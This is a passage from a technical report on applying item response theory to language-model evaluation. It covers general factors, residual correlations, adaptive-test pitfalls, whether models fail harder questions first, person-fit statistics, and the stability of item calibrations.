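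Kearns also used the new factors to predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for model size alone. The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant, and about 70 percent of it came from one task. Size alone predicted scores so poorly that the company could not use a model's parameter count in place of a test of general ability.

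### What a general factor can hide

If there is a strong general factor, the company can use a few answers in some domains to predict roughly how the model will do in the others. But the same factor makes an overall score look more informative about each domain than it is.

Suppose one factor explains 75 percent of the variance in the company's forty domains, as in the ten benchmarks, and ability in each domain has a standard deviation of 1. The remaining 25 percent is specific to each domain and has a standard deviation of √0.25, or 0.5. If the tester knows a model's general ability exactly, the uncertainty about its ability in an untested domain falls from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.5. Twelve well-matched questions with a discrimination of 1 would give the same reduction, so the tester would need 24 questions in the domain instead of 36 to reach a standard error of 0.316.

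Suppose a model's general ability predicts 95 percent correct answers in every domain. If users' questions have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, as in the earlier calculations, that ability is 2.94. Domain abilities within two standard deviations of it range from 1.94 to 3.94, or from 87 to 98 percent correct. About half of the forty domains would fall below 95 percent, and the weakest would typically be at about 87 percent. The model's average over all forty would still be between 94 and 95 percent, and it would not show which domains are weak.

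The real gaps may be smaller, because part of the 25 percent is measurement error. But the 75 percent figure comes from comparing models of very different strength. If the company chooses only among strong models, whose general ability varies half as much, the general factor would explain 43 percent of the differences between them. An overall ranking would then be a poor guide to which model is best at tax law.

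### AA-Omniscience as a test case

AA-Omniscience is useful for finding such gaps because it reports results for specific fields and has 42 topics, nearly the same number as the company's domains. Its 6,000 questions cover business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write questions from authoritative sources and to revise or discard ambiguous ones. They also tested models from many laboratories on the questions to make sure the questions were hard. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

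Models answer without search or other tools, and Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A model that is right half the time and wrong half the time scores 0, as does a model that never answers.

Jackson and colleagues compared this index with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks of general capability. They found that general intelligence did not reliably predict a good score. Llama 3.1 405B, by then an old model, did better than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, although both had higher general capability. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on general intelligence but badly on AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues give a scatter plot and examples like these but no correlation coefficient,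 so it isn't clear how weak the relationship is.

The index also combines how much a model knows with how often it guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The table separates the two for four models from 2025. The last three columns are approximate values calculated from the published accuracy and error rates.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partly correct | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
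| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku answered less than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but had a better index because it guessed much less often. Among models with published weights, accuracy rose with size, as expected from a general factor, while the tendency to guess wrongly did not consistently fall. The study is therefore stronger evidence for separating caution from knowledge than for dividing knowledge into many abilities. The company needs to measure both, because an adaptive test that marks answers only as right or wrong scores a refusal the same as a confident error.

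The results by domain bear more directly on the company's question. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. If one ability explained all the results, the same model should lead in every domain, apart from chance.

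Chance may explain some of these differences. A domain has 1,000 questions on average, and with that many, the index for a model like Claude 4.1 Opus has a standard error of about 2.6 points. For a single topic, which has 143 questions on average, the standard error is almost 7 points. A rise of nine places is probably too large to be only luck, but a new set of questions could easily change which model leads a domain. A factor analysis of the 42 topic scores would show how much of the variation is specific to a topic, but Jackson and colleagues don't report one.

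### Residual correlations and Yen's Q3

A missing ability also shows up in the answers to individual questions. Suppose a tester estimates one ability for all of pharmacology, but some models know blood thinners unusually well. Those models will do better on questions about blood thinners than their overall ability predicts, and models that know little about blood thinners will do worse. The answers are then not locally independent, because an answer about heparin helps to predict an answer about warfarin even when the tester knows the overall ability.

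Wendy Yen, a psychometrician, introduced a check for this in 1984, called Q3. For each answer, the tester subtracts the predicted chance of success from the result, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The difference is the residual. Q3 is the correlation between two questions' residuals across all the models. Here is an invented example in which both questions are equally difficult:

| Model | Predicted chance | Heparin | Residual | Warfarin | Residual |
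|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | Wrong | −0.3 | Wrong | −0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | Right | +0.6 | Right | +0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | Wrong | −0.5 | Wrong | −0.5 |
| D | 0.6 | Right | +0.4 | Wrong | −0.6 |
| E | 0.7 | Right | +0.3 | Right | +0.3 |

The two sets of residuals correlate at 0.60, which suggests that these questions share something besides general pharmacology, but five models are far too few to be sure. Even with 70 models, Q3 for a single pair has a standard error of about 0.12, so testers commonly investigate only pairs above about 0.2. Much smaller correlations can still seriously distort a test's results if they occur in every pair of questions.

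### How many questions a test is really worth

If residuals are independent, averaging n of them divides the variance by n. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The test is then only as precise as one with this many independent questions:

effective items = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 40 questions and a residual correlation of 0.05, this gives 40 / 2.95, or about 14.

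| Residual correlation ρ | 40 questions asked | 1,000 questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 39 | 560 |
| 0.01 | 29 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 20 |

The effective number of questions can't exceed 1/ρ, however long the test is. When ρ is 0.05, that limit is 20. Asking more questions about blood thinners makes the tester surer of what the model knows about them, but doesn't reveal much more about its knowledge of the rest of pharmacology.

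This can change the verdict on a domain. In the earlier example, a test of 36 questions had a standard error of 0.316, and the range around an estimated accuracy of 95 percent was 91 to 97 percent. With a residual correlation of 0.05, those 36 questions give only as much information as about 13 independent ones. The standard error rises to about 0.48, though the ordinary formula would still give 0.316, and the range widens to 88 to 98 percent.

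The formula also connects residual correlations to factor analysis. Suppose a tester asks only pharmacology questions but treats the answers as evidence of general ability, and pharmacology has an ability of its own with a standard deviation of 0.5. For questions with a discrimination of 1 and even odds of success, the residual correlation is about 0.06. The effective number of questions can't exceed 16, so the standard error can't fall below 0.5, which is also the standard deviation of the pharmacology ability. The questions appear dependent because the response model leaves out this second ability.

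### An estimate for Omni-MATH

An exploratory analysis of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, used about 1,000 problems and 70 models. It estimated the average residual correlation, ρ, at about 0.0008 from how quickly precision grew as problems were added. At that value, no test could be more precise than one with about 1,260 independent problems, but a 40-problem test would be almost as precise as one with 40 independent problems.

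The estimate of ρ is fragile. Even when one ability explains all the answers, the average Q3 is slightly below zero, at about −1/(n − 1), because the tester estimated ability from the same answers. For 1,000 problems this bias is −0.001, which is larger in magnitude than the final estimate, so the result depends heavily on how the bias is corrected. An early version mistakenly based the correction on the number of models and got 0.039, which would limit the test to 26 effective problems. Two later versions gave 0.0019 and 0.0013. With random sets of 200 problems, the estimate was 0.0015 with a standard deviation of 0.0010, so a company with a small item bank would be unlikely to measure ρ successfully this way.

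The calculation also assumes that every problem is equally informative and that informative problems are no more correlated than others. It treats differences between models as variation in one model's answers. All these assumptions are doubtful, though the data did match the predicted pattern of diminishing returns. The estimate suggests only that dependence can be small in a large, mixed set of problems in one subject.

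### Why adaptive tests may make it worse

A small average residual correlation can hide much larger correlations within topics. Suppose a bank has 25 topics of 40 questions each, with a residual correlation of 0.02 between questions on the same topic and none between questions on different topics. Only about 4 percent of pairs share a topic, so the average is 0.0008, the same as for Omni-MATH. A test of 40 questions drawn at random from the whole bank gives as much information as about 39 independent questions. If all 40 come from one topic, they give only as much as about 22.

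An adaptive test can unintentionally narrow to one topic. If most of the hard pharmacology questions are about rare interactions, a strong model will get mainly those. Calibration can make this worse, because it tends to overestimate the discrimination of questions that correlate closely with one another, and the selection rule favors questions with high discrimination. The test will then stop early with a small standard error that applies mostly to rare interactions.

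Whether this is an error depends on what the company wants to know. A test confined to rare interactions is ideal for judging the model on that topic, and the ability it measures is then the model's ability on rare interactions. If the company wants to judge the model on pharmacology as a whole, the test also needs questions from the rest of the subject.

A random sample of individual questions doesn't have this problem when the company only wants to know a model's accuracy on the bank. Its standard error depends on how the tester drew the questions and doesn't require assuming a single ability. But if the tester draws whole groups of questions, such as five about one patient, the answers within a group may be correlated, and the same formula applies.

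### Limits on content, item groups and several abilities

The simplest remedy is to limit how many questions come from each topic. Suppose a test has 40 questions, and questions on the same topic have a residual correlation of 0.05. If all 40 share a topic, the test is as informative as about 14 independent questions. With four questions from each of ten topics, it is as informative as about 35. The tester gives up a little Fisher information, since the question with the most may belong to a topic that has reached its limit, but the company gets a result that covers the domain.

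A tester who needs to keep related questions together can use a response model for item groups, which psychometricians call testlets. It adds a term, γ, for how well a particular language model does on a particular group:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ + γ − b))

A model that answers questions about blood thinners unusually well has a positive γ for that group of questions and an ordinary θ for pharmacology. The program estimates how much γ varies between models and widens the standard error of θ to account for that variation. For questions with a discrimination of 1 and a 50% chance of a correct answer, a residual correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.45 in γ.

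Multidimensional adaptive tests go further and estimate several abilities at once. In one common version, each question depends on a general ability θ₁ and the ability θ₂ of its own domain:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − h))

Here h sets how hard the question is. After each answer, the computer updates its estimates of all the abilities together, including those in domains it hasn't tested yet. It then picks the question that most reduces the uncertainty about the abilities the company cares about. Once one domain is well measured, the test moves to another. An example for language models is Krumdick and colleagues' method, which combined a general ability with a few narrower ones.

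With a general factor of 75 percent, the earlier calculation suggests that such a test could need 24 questions per domain instead of 36, or 960 instead of 1,440 across all forty domains. But like partial pooling, it pulls the estimates for exceptional domains towards the model's general level, so a company looking for weak domains should also check each domain's own results.

Measuring abilities separately can help when they differ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared a 25-question truthfulness test with a test of the same length spread over all eight safety benchmarks. Model rankings from the truthfulness test had a correlation of 0.73 with rankings on the full TruthfulQA benchmark, compared with 0.60 for the mixed test. Part of this difference must come from the mixed test having fewer truthfulness questions.

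Krumdick and colleagues' comparison suggested that adding more abilities within a narrow task may bring little benefit. It also adds parameters to estimate, and most studies have only a few hundred models for calibration. For the company, one ability per domain is a reasonable place to start, as long as the test covers the domain's main topics and someone checks whether results on any topic are much worse than on the rest.

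## Whether models fail the harder questions first

An adaptive test that covers every topic in a domain can still give misleading results if a language model's errors aren't concentrated in the harder questions. The test rarely gives a strong language model easy questions, because the test's response model predicts that it would get them right.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a pharmacology question bank has five levels of difficulty, with 100 questions at each, and two models each get 400 of the 500 questions right. The orderly model's mistakes are almost all on hard questions, while the scattered model gets a fifth of the questions wrong at every level.

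| Level | Difficulty b | Orderly model | Scattered model | Adaptive test's prediction for the scattered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 100% | 80% | over 99% |
| 2 | −1 | 100% | 80% | over 99% |
| 3 | 0 | 98% | 80% | 99% |
| 4 | 1 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Overall | | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The company could let the orderly model answer questions up to level 3 and send the rest to a pharmacist. No such cutoff would work for the scattered model, because it is as likely to get an easy question wrong as a hard one.

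The last column shows what happens if the company gives the scattered model an adaptive test. The model gets most of its early questions right, so the test gets harder and soon consists mainly of level-5 questions, which the model still answers correctly 80 percent of the time. With a discrimination of 1.5, that implies an ability of 2 + ln 4 / 1.5, or 2.92. The two-parameter formula then predicts almost perfect results on the easy questions and an overall accuracy of about 95 percent, so the company would approve the model even though it gets one answer in five wrong.

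A random sample would put both models at about 80 percent. Real models fall between these two, so the important measure is how many easy questions they miss.

### Difficulty defined by models' answers

*ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about shortened benchmarks by assuming that success falls with difficulty, and it checks that assumption on 20 real models for each of four benchmarks (MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag and WinoGrande). It estimates each question's difficulty from models' answers, runs every model repeatedly, and plots each model's success rate against difficulty. In all 80 plots, success is high on the easiest questions, drops around some threshold and stays low after that. Stronger models have their thresholds at harder questions.

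A difficulty limit requires this pattern, but the plots may make the ordering look tidier than it is. If the models in a plot also helped to set the difficulties, accuracy is bound to fall somewhat on the harder questions. Suppose 20 models each miss a random fifth of the questions, and no question is harder than any other. By luck, the models will still miss some questions more often than others. If a researcher ranks the questions by how many of the 20 models missed them, the models will average 92 percent on the easiest fifth and 67 percent on the hardest. The declines that Huang and colleagues describe are larger, so luck can't explain the whole pattern.

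The trend line in each plot is also a moving average over neighbouring questions, which can hide scattered failures. Suppose 2 percent of the easy MMLU questions come from one subject, and a model gets only half of those right. The line drops by one percentage point, which is too small to notice, even though the company should not trust the model in that subject.

The formula behind the plots gives every model and every question five numbers besides difficulty, so a question can be easy for most models and hard for a particular one. The plots are good evidence that success falls with difficulty on average, but to find the exceptions, the company would have to look at the easy questions a model missed.

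### Difficulty defined by people

Users don't know which questions other models tend to get wrong. They judge difficulty by what people find hard, so they expect a model that can answer advanced chemistry questions to answer basic ones too.

Several of the researchers behind the demand scales had tested this expectation earlier, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. They rated the difficulty of all the tasks on one scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail.

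Models clearly succeeded less often as questions got harder, but no model could be fully trusted at any range of difficulty. Some models that could add very long numbers got "Add 3913 and 92" wrong. No LLaMA model reached 60 percent even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect from the easiest questions up to medium difficulty.

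Two other things made the errors more dangerous. Models did not decline to answer more often as questions got harder, and GPT-4 hardly ever declined. People who checked the answers also accepted many wrong ones. They caught nearly all the errors only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple.

All these models are now old. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but these examples can't show how often such failures happen.

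### Results from models of 2025 and 2026

More recent studies suggest that models fail the harder questions first most consistently when the harder questions require more steps. This is to be expected, because each step is another chance to fail. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes ten steps about 90 percent of the time and 20 steps about 82 percent.

*Certify What You Plant* (2026) tested this with 600 logic problems that needed between 1 and 20 steps, with no shortcuts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b went from near-perfect on short proofs to almost complete failure on long ones, and extra reasoning effort barely helped. Gemma-4-31B made about ten errors in all, mostly on the longest proofs. In an older dataset, the stated length of a proof often differed from the number of steps it required, and the number of general rules in a problem helped to predict errors even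 after allowing for length. A poor measure of difficulty can therefore hide a real tendency to fail harder problems first.

Scores show a similar decline on engineering questions. On the transport questions in *TRIP-Evaluate* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell from about 95 percent on medium questions to 50 percent on hard ones, which combined nested formulas with several conditions. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by only 14 points. In a domain like this one, a company could reasonably look for a difficulty level above which a model should not be trusted.

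On factual questions, models' failures follow difficulty less closely. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, gave 30 open models 8,640 French quiz questions on 288 topics. The quiz writers had written beginner, intermediate and expert questions for each topic, all with four options. Average accuracy was 60 percent on beginner questions, 52 percent on intermediate ones and 48 percent on expert ones. After a correction for guessing, these figures fall to about 47, 36 and 31 percent. Models do worse on harder questions, but a model that knows fewer than half of the beginner answers can't be trusted at any of the three levels.

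A question's topic often mattered more than its difficulty level. All 30 models correctly answered a question about the diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, a town in India, but only four identified what is on the pin that Katniss receives in *The Hunger Games*. Mosolova and Seddah then gave five French speakers the questions from the six topics on which the models did worst. The people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models' scores at every level stayed close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

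Part of that flat line comes from how the researchers chose the topics, since a model that is already guessing can't get worse on harder questions. Five people is also a small group, and the models had at most 70 billion parameters and could not reason before answering. But the result makes sense, because a person who follows a subject usually learns the basics before the details, whereas a model may have seen very little text about it. The boundary of such a model's knowledge lies between topics, and within a weak topic even the easiest question would be too hard.

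Stronger models can also do well on questions that people find very hard. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and grouped the puzzles by how many of three human attempts had succeeded. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 18 percent of the puzzles where all three attempts had failed and 47 percent of those where all three had succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles where all three attempts had failed. The researchers inspected those 43 puzzles and found no single cause.

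Models can also fail questions that people find easy. People averaged 96 percent on the visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which include counting tangled loops, while GPT-5.5 got 11 percent and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5 percent. This is weak evidence about a text-only pharmacology test, but it shows that what is hard for a strong model can differ greatly from what is hard for people. *BrainBench* (2026) is closer to ordinary questioning. Its 100 common-sense questions were meant to be trivial for people, though its designers did not test this. All eight Claude and GPT models tested failed the same three questions every time and solved the same ten every time, and some categories contained questions of both kinds.

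In professional domains, errors may cluster by type of question. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports near-perfect accuracy for all five models. Most of their errors were on questions that required probability calculations or concerned knowledge that is still changing. Models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. A company could use such a pattern to set a rule, such as requiring a geneticist to check every risk calculation.

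### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

The studies so far compare broad levels of difficulty. An adaptive test also needs difficulties for individual questions, and these agree less well.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compares 18 open models with students on multiple-choice questions from real examinations. The questions include 549 in reading, history and economics from an American national assessment, and 504 in reading for learners of English. For each question, the paper compares the share of students who answered correctly with the probability that a model assigned to the right option. If the same questions are hard for a model and for the students, the two measures should be positively correlated.

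Models agreed best with students on reading questions for intermediate learners of English, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. In the American assessment, most of the clear correlations were in reading and eighth-grade history, and few were in economics. On some fourth-grade history questions the correlation was negative, meaning the models were more confident on questions that students found harder. Larger models agreed with students no better than smaller ones did. Unreliable student data can't explain the weak results, because the students' answers matched the item parameters almost perfectly.

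Results in mathematics vary widely. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an algebra study by Liu and colleagues (2025), GPT-3.5 ranked questions by difficulty almost as students did, with a correlation of 0.87. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of −0.52 between the accuracy of 35 models on 2,000 problems and the difficulty ratings those problems had received from a mathematics-competition community. Accuracy tended to fall as difficulty rose, but the relationship was only moderate.

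Models' rankings of which questions are hard seem to match one another more closely than they match people's. In the word puzzles studied in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), over 80 percent of people found words such as "data" and "papa", while the models missed them more than 92 percent of the time. The models' difficulty rankings correlated with each other at 0.46 on average, higher than any model's agreement with people, though the two were measured slightly differently.

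Other studies test whether models can estimate how hard a question is for people. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) has models rate the difficulty of questions from Brazil's national school examination. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found that models judge difficulty poorly when asked directly, but that results from simulated classrooms, in which a model plays students of different abilities, correlated with real results at 0.75 to 0.82. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) could read human difficulty ratings from models' internal activations. These studies don't show which questions the models themselves get wrong, because a model may know what people find hard without finding it hard itself.

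### Person fit and the l_z statistic

A tester can check whether a model's failures are too disorderly for its ability estimate to mean much. Psychometricians use this kind of check, called person fit, to find people whose answers don't match their estimated ability, such as a weak pupil who copied the answers to the hardest questions. One of the most popular measures is l_z, which Drasgow and colleagues introduced in 1985.

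For each answer, the tester takes the probability that the response model gave to what happened. That is P for a right answer and 1 − P for a wrong one. The sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, L, is low if the answers contain many surprises. The tester then compares L with its expected value:

l_z = (L − expected L) / (standard deviation of L)

expected L = sum of [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

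variance of L = sum of P(1 − P) × [ln(P / (1 − P))]²

Two hypothetical models answer the same six questions, and each gets three right. The Rasch model therefore gives them the same estimated ability and, on any given question, the same predicted chance of success.

| Question | Chance of success | Orderly model | Logarithm | Scattered model | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Right | −0.05 | Wrong | −3.00 |
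| 2 | 90% | Right | −0.11 | Right | −0.11 |
| 3 | 70% | Right | −0.36 | Wrong | −1.20 |
| 4 | 30% | Wrong | −0.36 | Right | −1.20 |
| 5 | 10% | Wrong | −0.11 | Right | −2.30 |
| 6 | 5% | Wrong | −0.05 | Wrong | −0.05 |
| L | | | −1.0 | | −7.9 |

L has an expected value of −2.3 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so l_z is about 0.9 for the orderly model and about −4.0 for the scattered model. More than half of the scattered model's shortfall comes from missing the easiest question.

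Testers used to treat l_z as a standard normal variable, which would fall below −1.64 by chance 5 percent of the time. As *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains, Snijders showed in 2001 that this is wrong when the ability is estimated. The estimate is fitted to the same answers used to compute l_z, so l_z varies less than a standard normal variable and the usual cutoff catches too few cases. Snijders also derived a correction.

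Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided the problem by taking their cutoff from real models. They calculated l_z for 171 models on 196 harmful requests and flagged any result below the 10th percentile. They then told models to be as cautious as possible, either on every request or only on some. Person fit flagged at least 80 percent of the selective cases in every version of the experiment, but only 35 percent of the uniform ones. A uniform change is harder to detect because it mostly looks like a different ability and leaves the pattern of answers plausible.

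The company could therefore use l_z as a warning of a weak topic within a domain, but not of a model that is slightly worse everywhere. A 10 percent cutoff would also produce about four false alarms in forty sound domains. That is acceptable if the company responds to each alarm by setting aside the ability estimate for that domain and measuring accuracy with a random sample.

l_z works badly on answers from an adaptive test. When P is one half, right and wrong answers are equally likely, so neither is more surprising than the other. A well-targeted test consists almost entirely of questions with P close to one half, so even the scattered model could pass the check.

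The company can fix this by adding some questions that the language model should find very easy. Suppose it adds 20 per domain on which the response model predicts 99 percent success. A language model that fits the prediction will miss two or more of the 20 less than 2 percent of the time. The scattered model, which is right 80 percent of the time at every level of difficulty, will miss two or more about 93 percent of the time. This adds 800 questions across all forty domains.

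### Banks calibrated on people

The medical test described earlier used question difficulties estimated from students' answers. If different questions are hard for students and for models, these estimates can make a model look more reliable on easy questions than it is.

Suppose difficulties for students and for models both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.5, near the top of the range for the reading questions. A question that is two units easier than average for students is, on average, only one unit easier for models, and many will be harder than that. If the questions have a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 2.94 would be expected to miss 0.7 percent of them based on the students' difficulties, but it would miss about 2.7 percent, nearly four times as many. On questions of average difficulty for students, it would get 93 percent right instead of the expected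 95.

The loss of efficiency is much smaller. A typical question would be about 0.9 units from its intended difficulty, which reduces its Fisher information by less than a fifth. A bank calibrated on people may therefore still rank models well with few questions, but give poor forecasts of how they will do on the easy questions users ask.

In the medical bank, difficulties for students vary so little that their order hardly affects which questions the test selects. But difficulties for models may vary much more. If nearly every model misses a question that students find ordinary, the bank still lists it as ordinary. Person fit would help here, because it would flag those failures as unexpected. In a bank calibrated on models, the same question would have a high difficulty, so person fit would not flag a failure that all models share.

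A company whose question bank was calibrated on people could give the questions to a few dozen models and check, in each domain, whether the questions that models miss most often are also the hardest for people. Some of the models should be weak enough to make mistakes, since the best ones will get nearly all the easier questions right. In domains where the order of difficulty differs between models and people, the company should recalibrate the questions on models or rely on a random sample of questions.

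Difficulty for people has the advantage that a pharmacist can judge whether a new question is elementary even if no model has answered it. A limit is useful only if someone can tell which side of it a new question falls on. If a model's errors in a domain don't follow difficulty for people, the company can still approve or reject the model on its overall accuracy there, but it can't tell users that the easy questions are safe.

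## Whether item calibrations last as models change

Suppose the company calibrated its question bank on 50 models and estimated a pharmacology item's difficulty at 1.2, then repeated the calibration a year later on 50 newer models and got 0.4. The company can't tell why from these two estimates alone. The item may not have changed, because estimates from 50 models are rough. If so, the company should add more models to the calibration. The item may have become easier, perhaps because its answer leaked into training data. If the answer leaked, the company should replace the item. Or the item may always have been easy for one family of models that makes up more of the newer sample, in which case the company should check whether the item is fair to the other families.

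### How many models a calibration needs

Calibration estimates an item's difficulty most precisely when each model has about even odds of answering the item correctly. With N such models and a discrimination of 1, the standard error is about 2/√N, or 0.28 for 50 models. The difference between two such calibrations has a standard error of 0.40. A change of 0.8 is two standard errors, so in a bank of 300 items, about 14 would change by at least that much by chance.

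Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied such errors by simulation, since nobody knows the true difficulty of a real item. They took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial answers under three response models, and checked what four estimation methods could recover:

- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities and finds the item parameters that make the answers most probable.
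- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters, which is thorough but slow.
- Variational inference speeds up the calculation by using a simpler approximation.
- A pseudo-Siamese neural network learns about models and items in two parallel branches. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, introduced it using results from just 12 models.

Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods sometimes could not handle large benchmarks. The faster methods could, but their item parameters and rankings were sometimes unreliable when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Both conditions are common in practice. For example, a company might calibrate on forty small open models and five very strong ones. If all the small models miss an item and all the strong ones get it right, its difficulty could be anywhere between the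 two groups' ability levels.

A traditional rule for human tests is to fit the two-parameter model with at least 200 test-takers. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) used 15, and the two-parameter fit failed to converge. The estimated abilities ran from −15.9 to 11.1, on a scale where almost everyone normally falls between −3 and 3. The Rasch model, which has half as many item parameters, did converge.

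Sun and colleagues defend a calibration based on 12 models by repeating it with each model left out in turn. The item difficulties hardly changed, with average correlations of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. But this check is very easy to pass. Even if every answer were a coin toss, difficulties measured as the share of models that missed each item would have a correlation of √(11/12), or about 0.96, when one of the 12 models was left out.

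Splitting the models into separate groups is a better check. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), item difficulties estimated from two random groups of 500 open models correlated at 0.992. This rules out sampling noise as a serious problem for difficulty estimates at this scale. But the 1,000 models came from only 50 combinations of family and size, so the two groups contained closely related models, and the result doesn't show that the difficulties would hold for a new family.

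### Why the best-looking items disappoint

Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty, and an adaptive test makes the errors worse by choosing items with high estimates. Suppose 500 items all have a true discrimination of 1, and the estimates have a standard error of 0.4. The 25 items that look best will have an average estimate of about 1.8, entirely by luck. When they are estimated again on a new group of models, that average will fall back to 1.

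Fisher information depends on the square of discrimination, so the test will overstate the information from each of these items by a factor of more than three. It will stop after 11 well-matched items and report a standard error of 0.316, but 11 items with a discrimination of 1 can't bring the standard error below about 0.52.

Real losses can be larger than in this example. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their set of models in half, the top items kept only 28 percent of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. This is partly because some discrimination estimates grow without limit. In a small sample, an item can easily separate the stronger models perfectly from the weaker ones by chance, and the best-fitting curve is then a vertical step with infinite discrimination.

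A prior on discrimination prevents this by pulling extreme estimates towards ordinary values, most strongly where the data are weakest. With suitable priors, the two figures rose to 68 and 76 percent. The company should still expect its best-looking items to be somewhat worse than estimated, and can measure how much worse by repeating the split on its own item bank.

### Calibrating from answer probabilities

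Calibrating on more models takes a lot of compute, so some researchers try to learn more from each one. On a multiple-choice question, one model may give the right option a probability of 0.95 and another only 0.45. If both choose that option, an ordinary calibration records only that both were correct.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) uses the probabilities as partial marks. The two-parameter curve gives the expected mark, whether the mark is a fraction or just 0 or 1, so models with and without available probabilities can share one calibration. In simulations that began with 100 models scored only as right or wrong, adding 50 models with probabilities gave slightly more accurate item parameters than adding 100 more models scored as right or wrong.

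When Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models that supplied probabilities and added models that supplied only right-or-wrong answers, the item estimates at first got worse, because the method gives noisy and precise answers equal weight. The size of the saving depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and they had to assume that noise level.

The method suits the company less well than these results suggest. Many commercial models don't provide their probabilities. A model that reasons before answering has no single probability for its answer, because the answer depends on reasoning that can vary from run to run.

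The probability a model gives the right option can also differ from its success rate. A model that gives the right option a probability of 60 percent on every item will always be right if it picks its most probable option, but its average partial mark will be only 0.6. Takayama and Shimizu found a similar gap in MMLU records for 22 models that had both types of answer, where right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates than probabilities did. The company can use probabilities to help calibrate items, but it should use actual answers to measure whether a model meets a 95 percent threshold.

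### Items that really change

When new models are better at everything in a domain, their ability has risen and the items are as hard as before. Drift means some items have become easier or harder relative to the others.

Leaked questions are the most obvious reason item calibrations go out of date. Once a question and its answer are in the training data, a model may answer correctly from memory. The item becomes easier, and it may also discriminate less, because a weak model that has seen it can do better on it than a strong one that hasn't.

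New training methods change item parameters more unevenly. Training a model to reason at length should help it more with a dosage calculation than with the name of an enzyme. In Takayama and Shimizu's calibration, 121 of 270 high-school mathematics items had a discrimination of zero. Most of the models in that study had to choose an option without first working through the problem. Models that reason first would probably solve many of those problems, so the old parameters would be almost useless for measuring those models.

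Tools also make items easier. A search engine makes obscure facts easy to find, and a calculator removes arithmetic errors, so a calibration done without tools doesn't apply to a product that has them. Items can get harder too. If doctors revise a treatment guideline and nobody updates the answer key, newer models will lose marks for giving the current advice.

Most studies of successive models follow total scores, which can't separate drift in item calibrations from changes in ability. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of four open model families on the same 200 items from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by 8 points on average between successive generations, when about 2 would be expected by chance, and 47.5 percent of the changes were declines. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA rose from 42.5 to 51.3 percent,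 then fell to 24.7.

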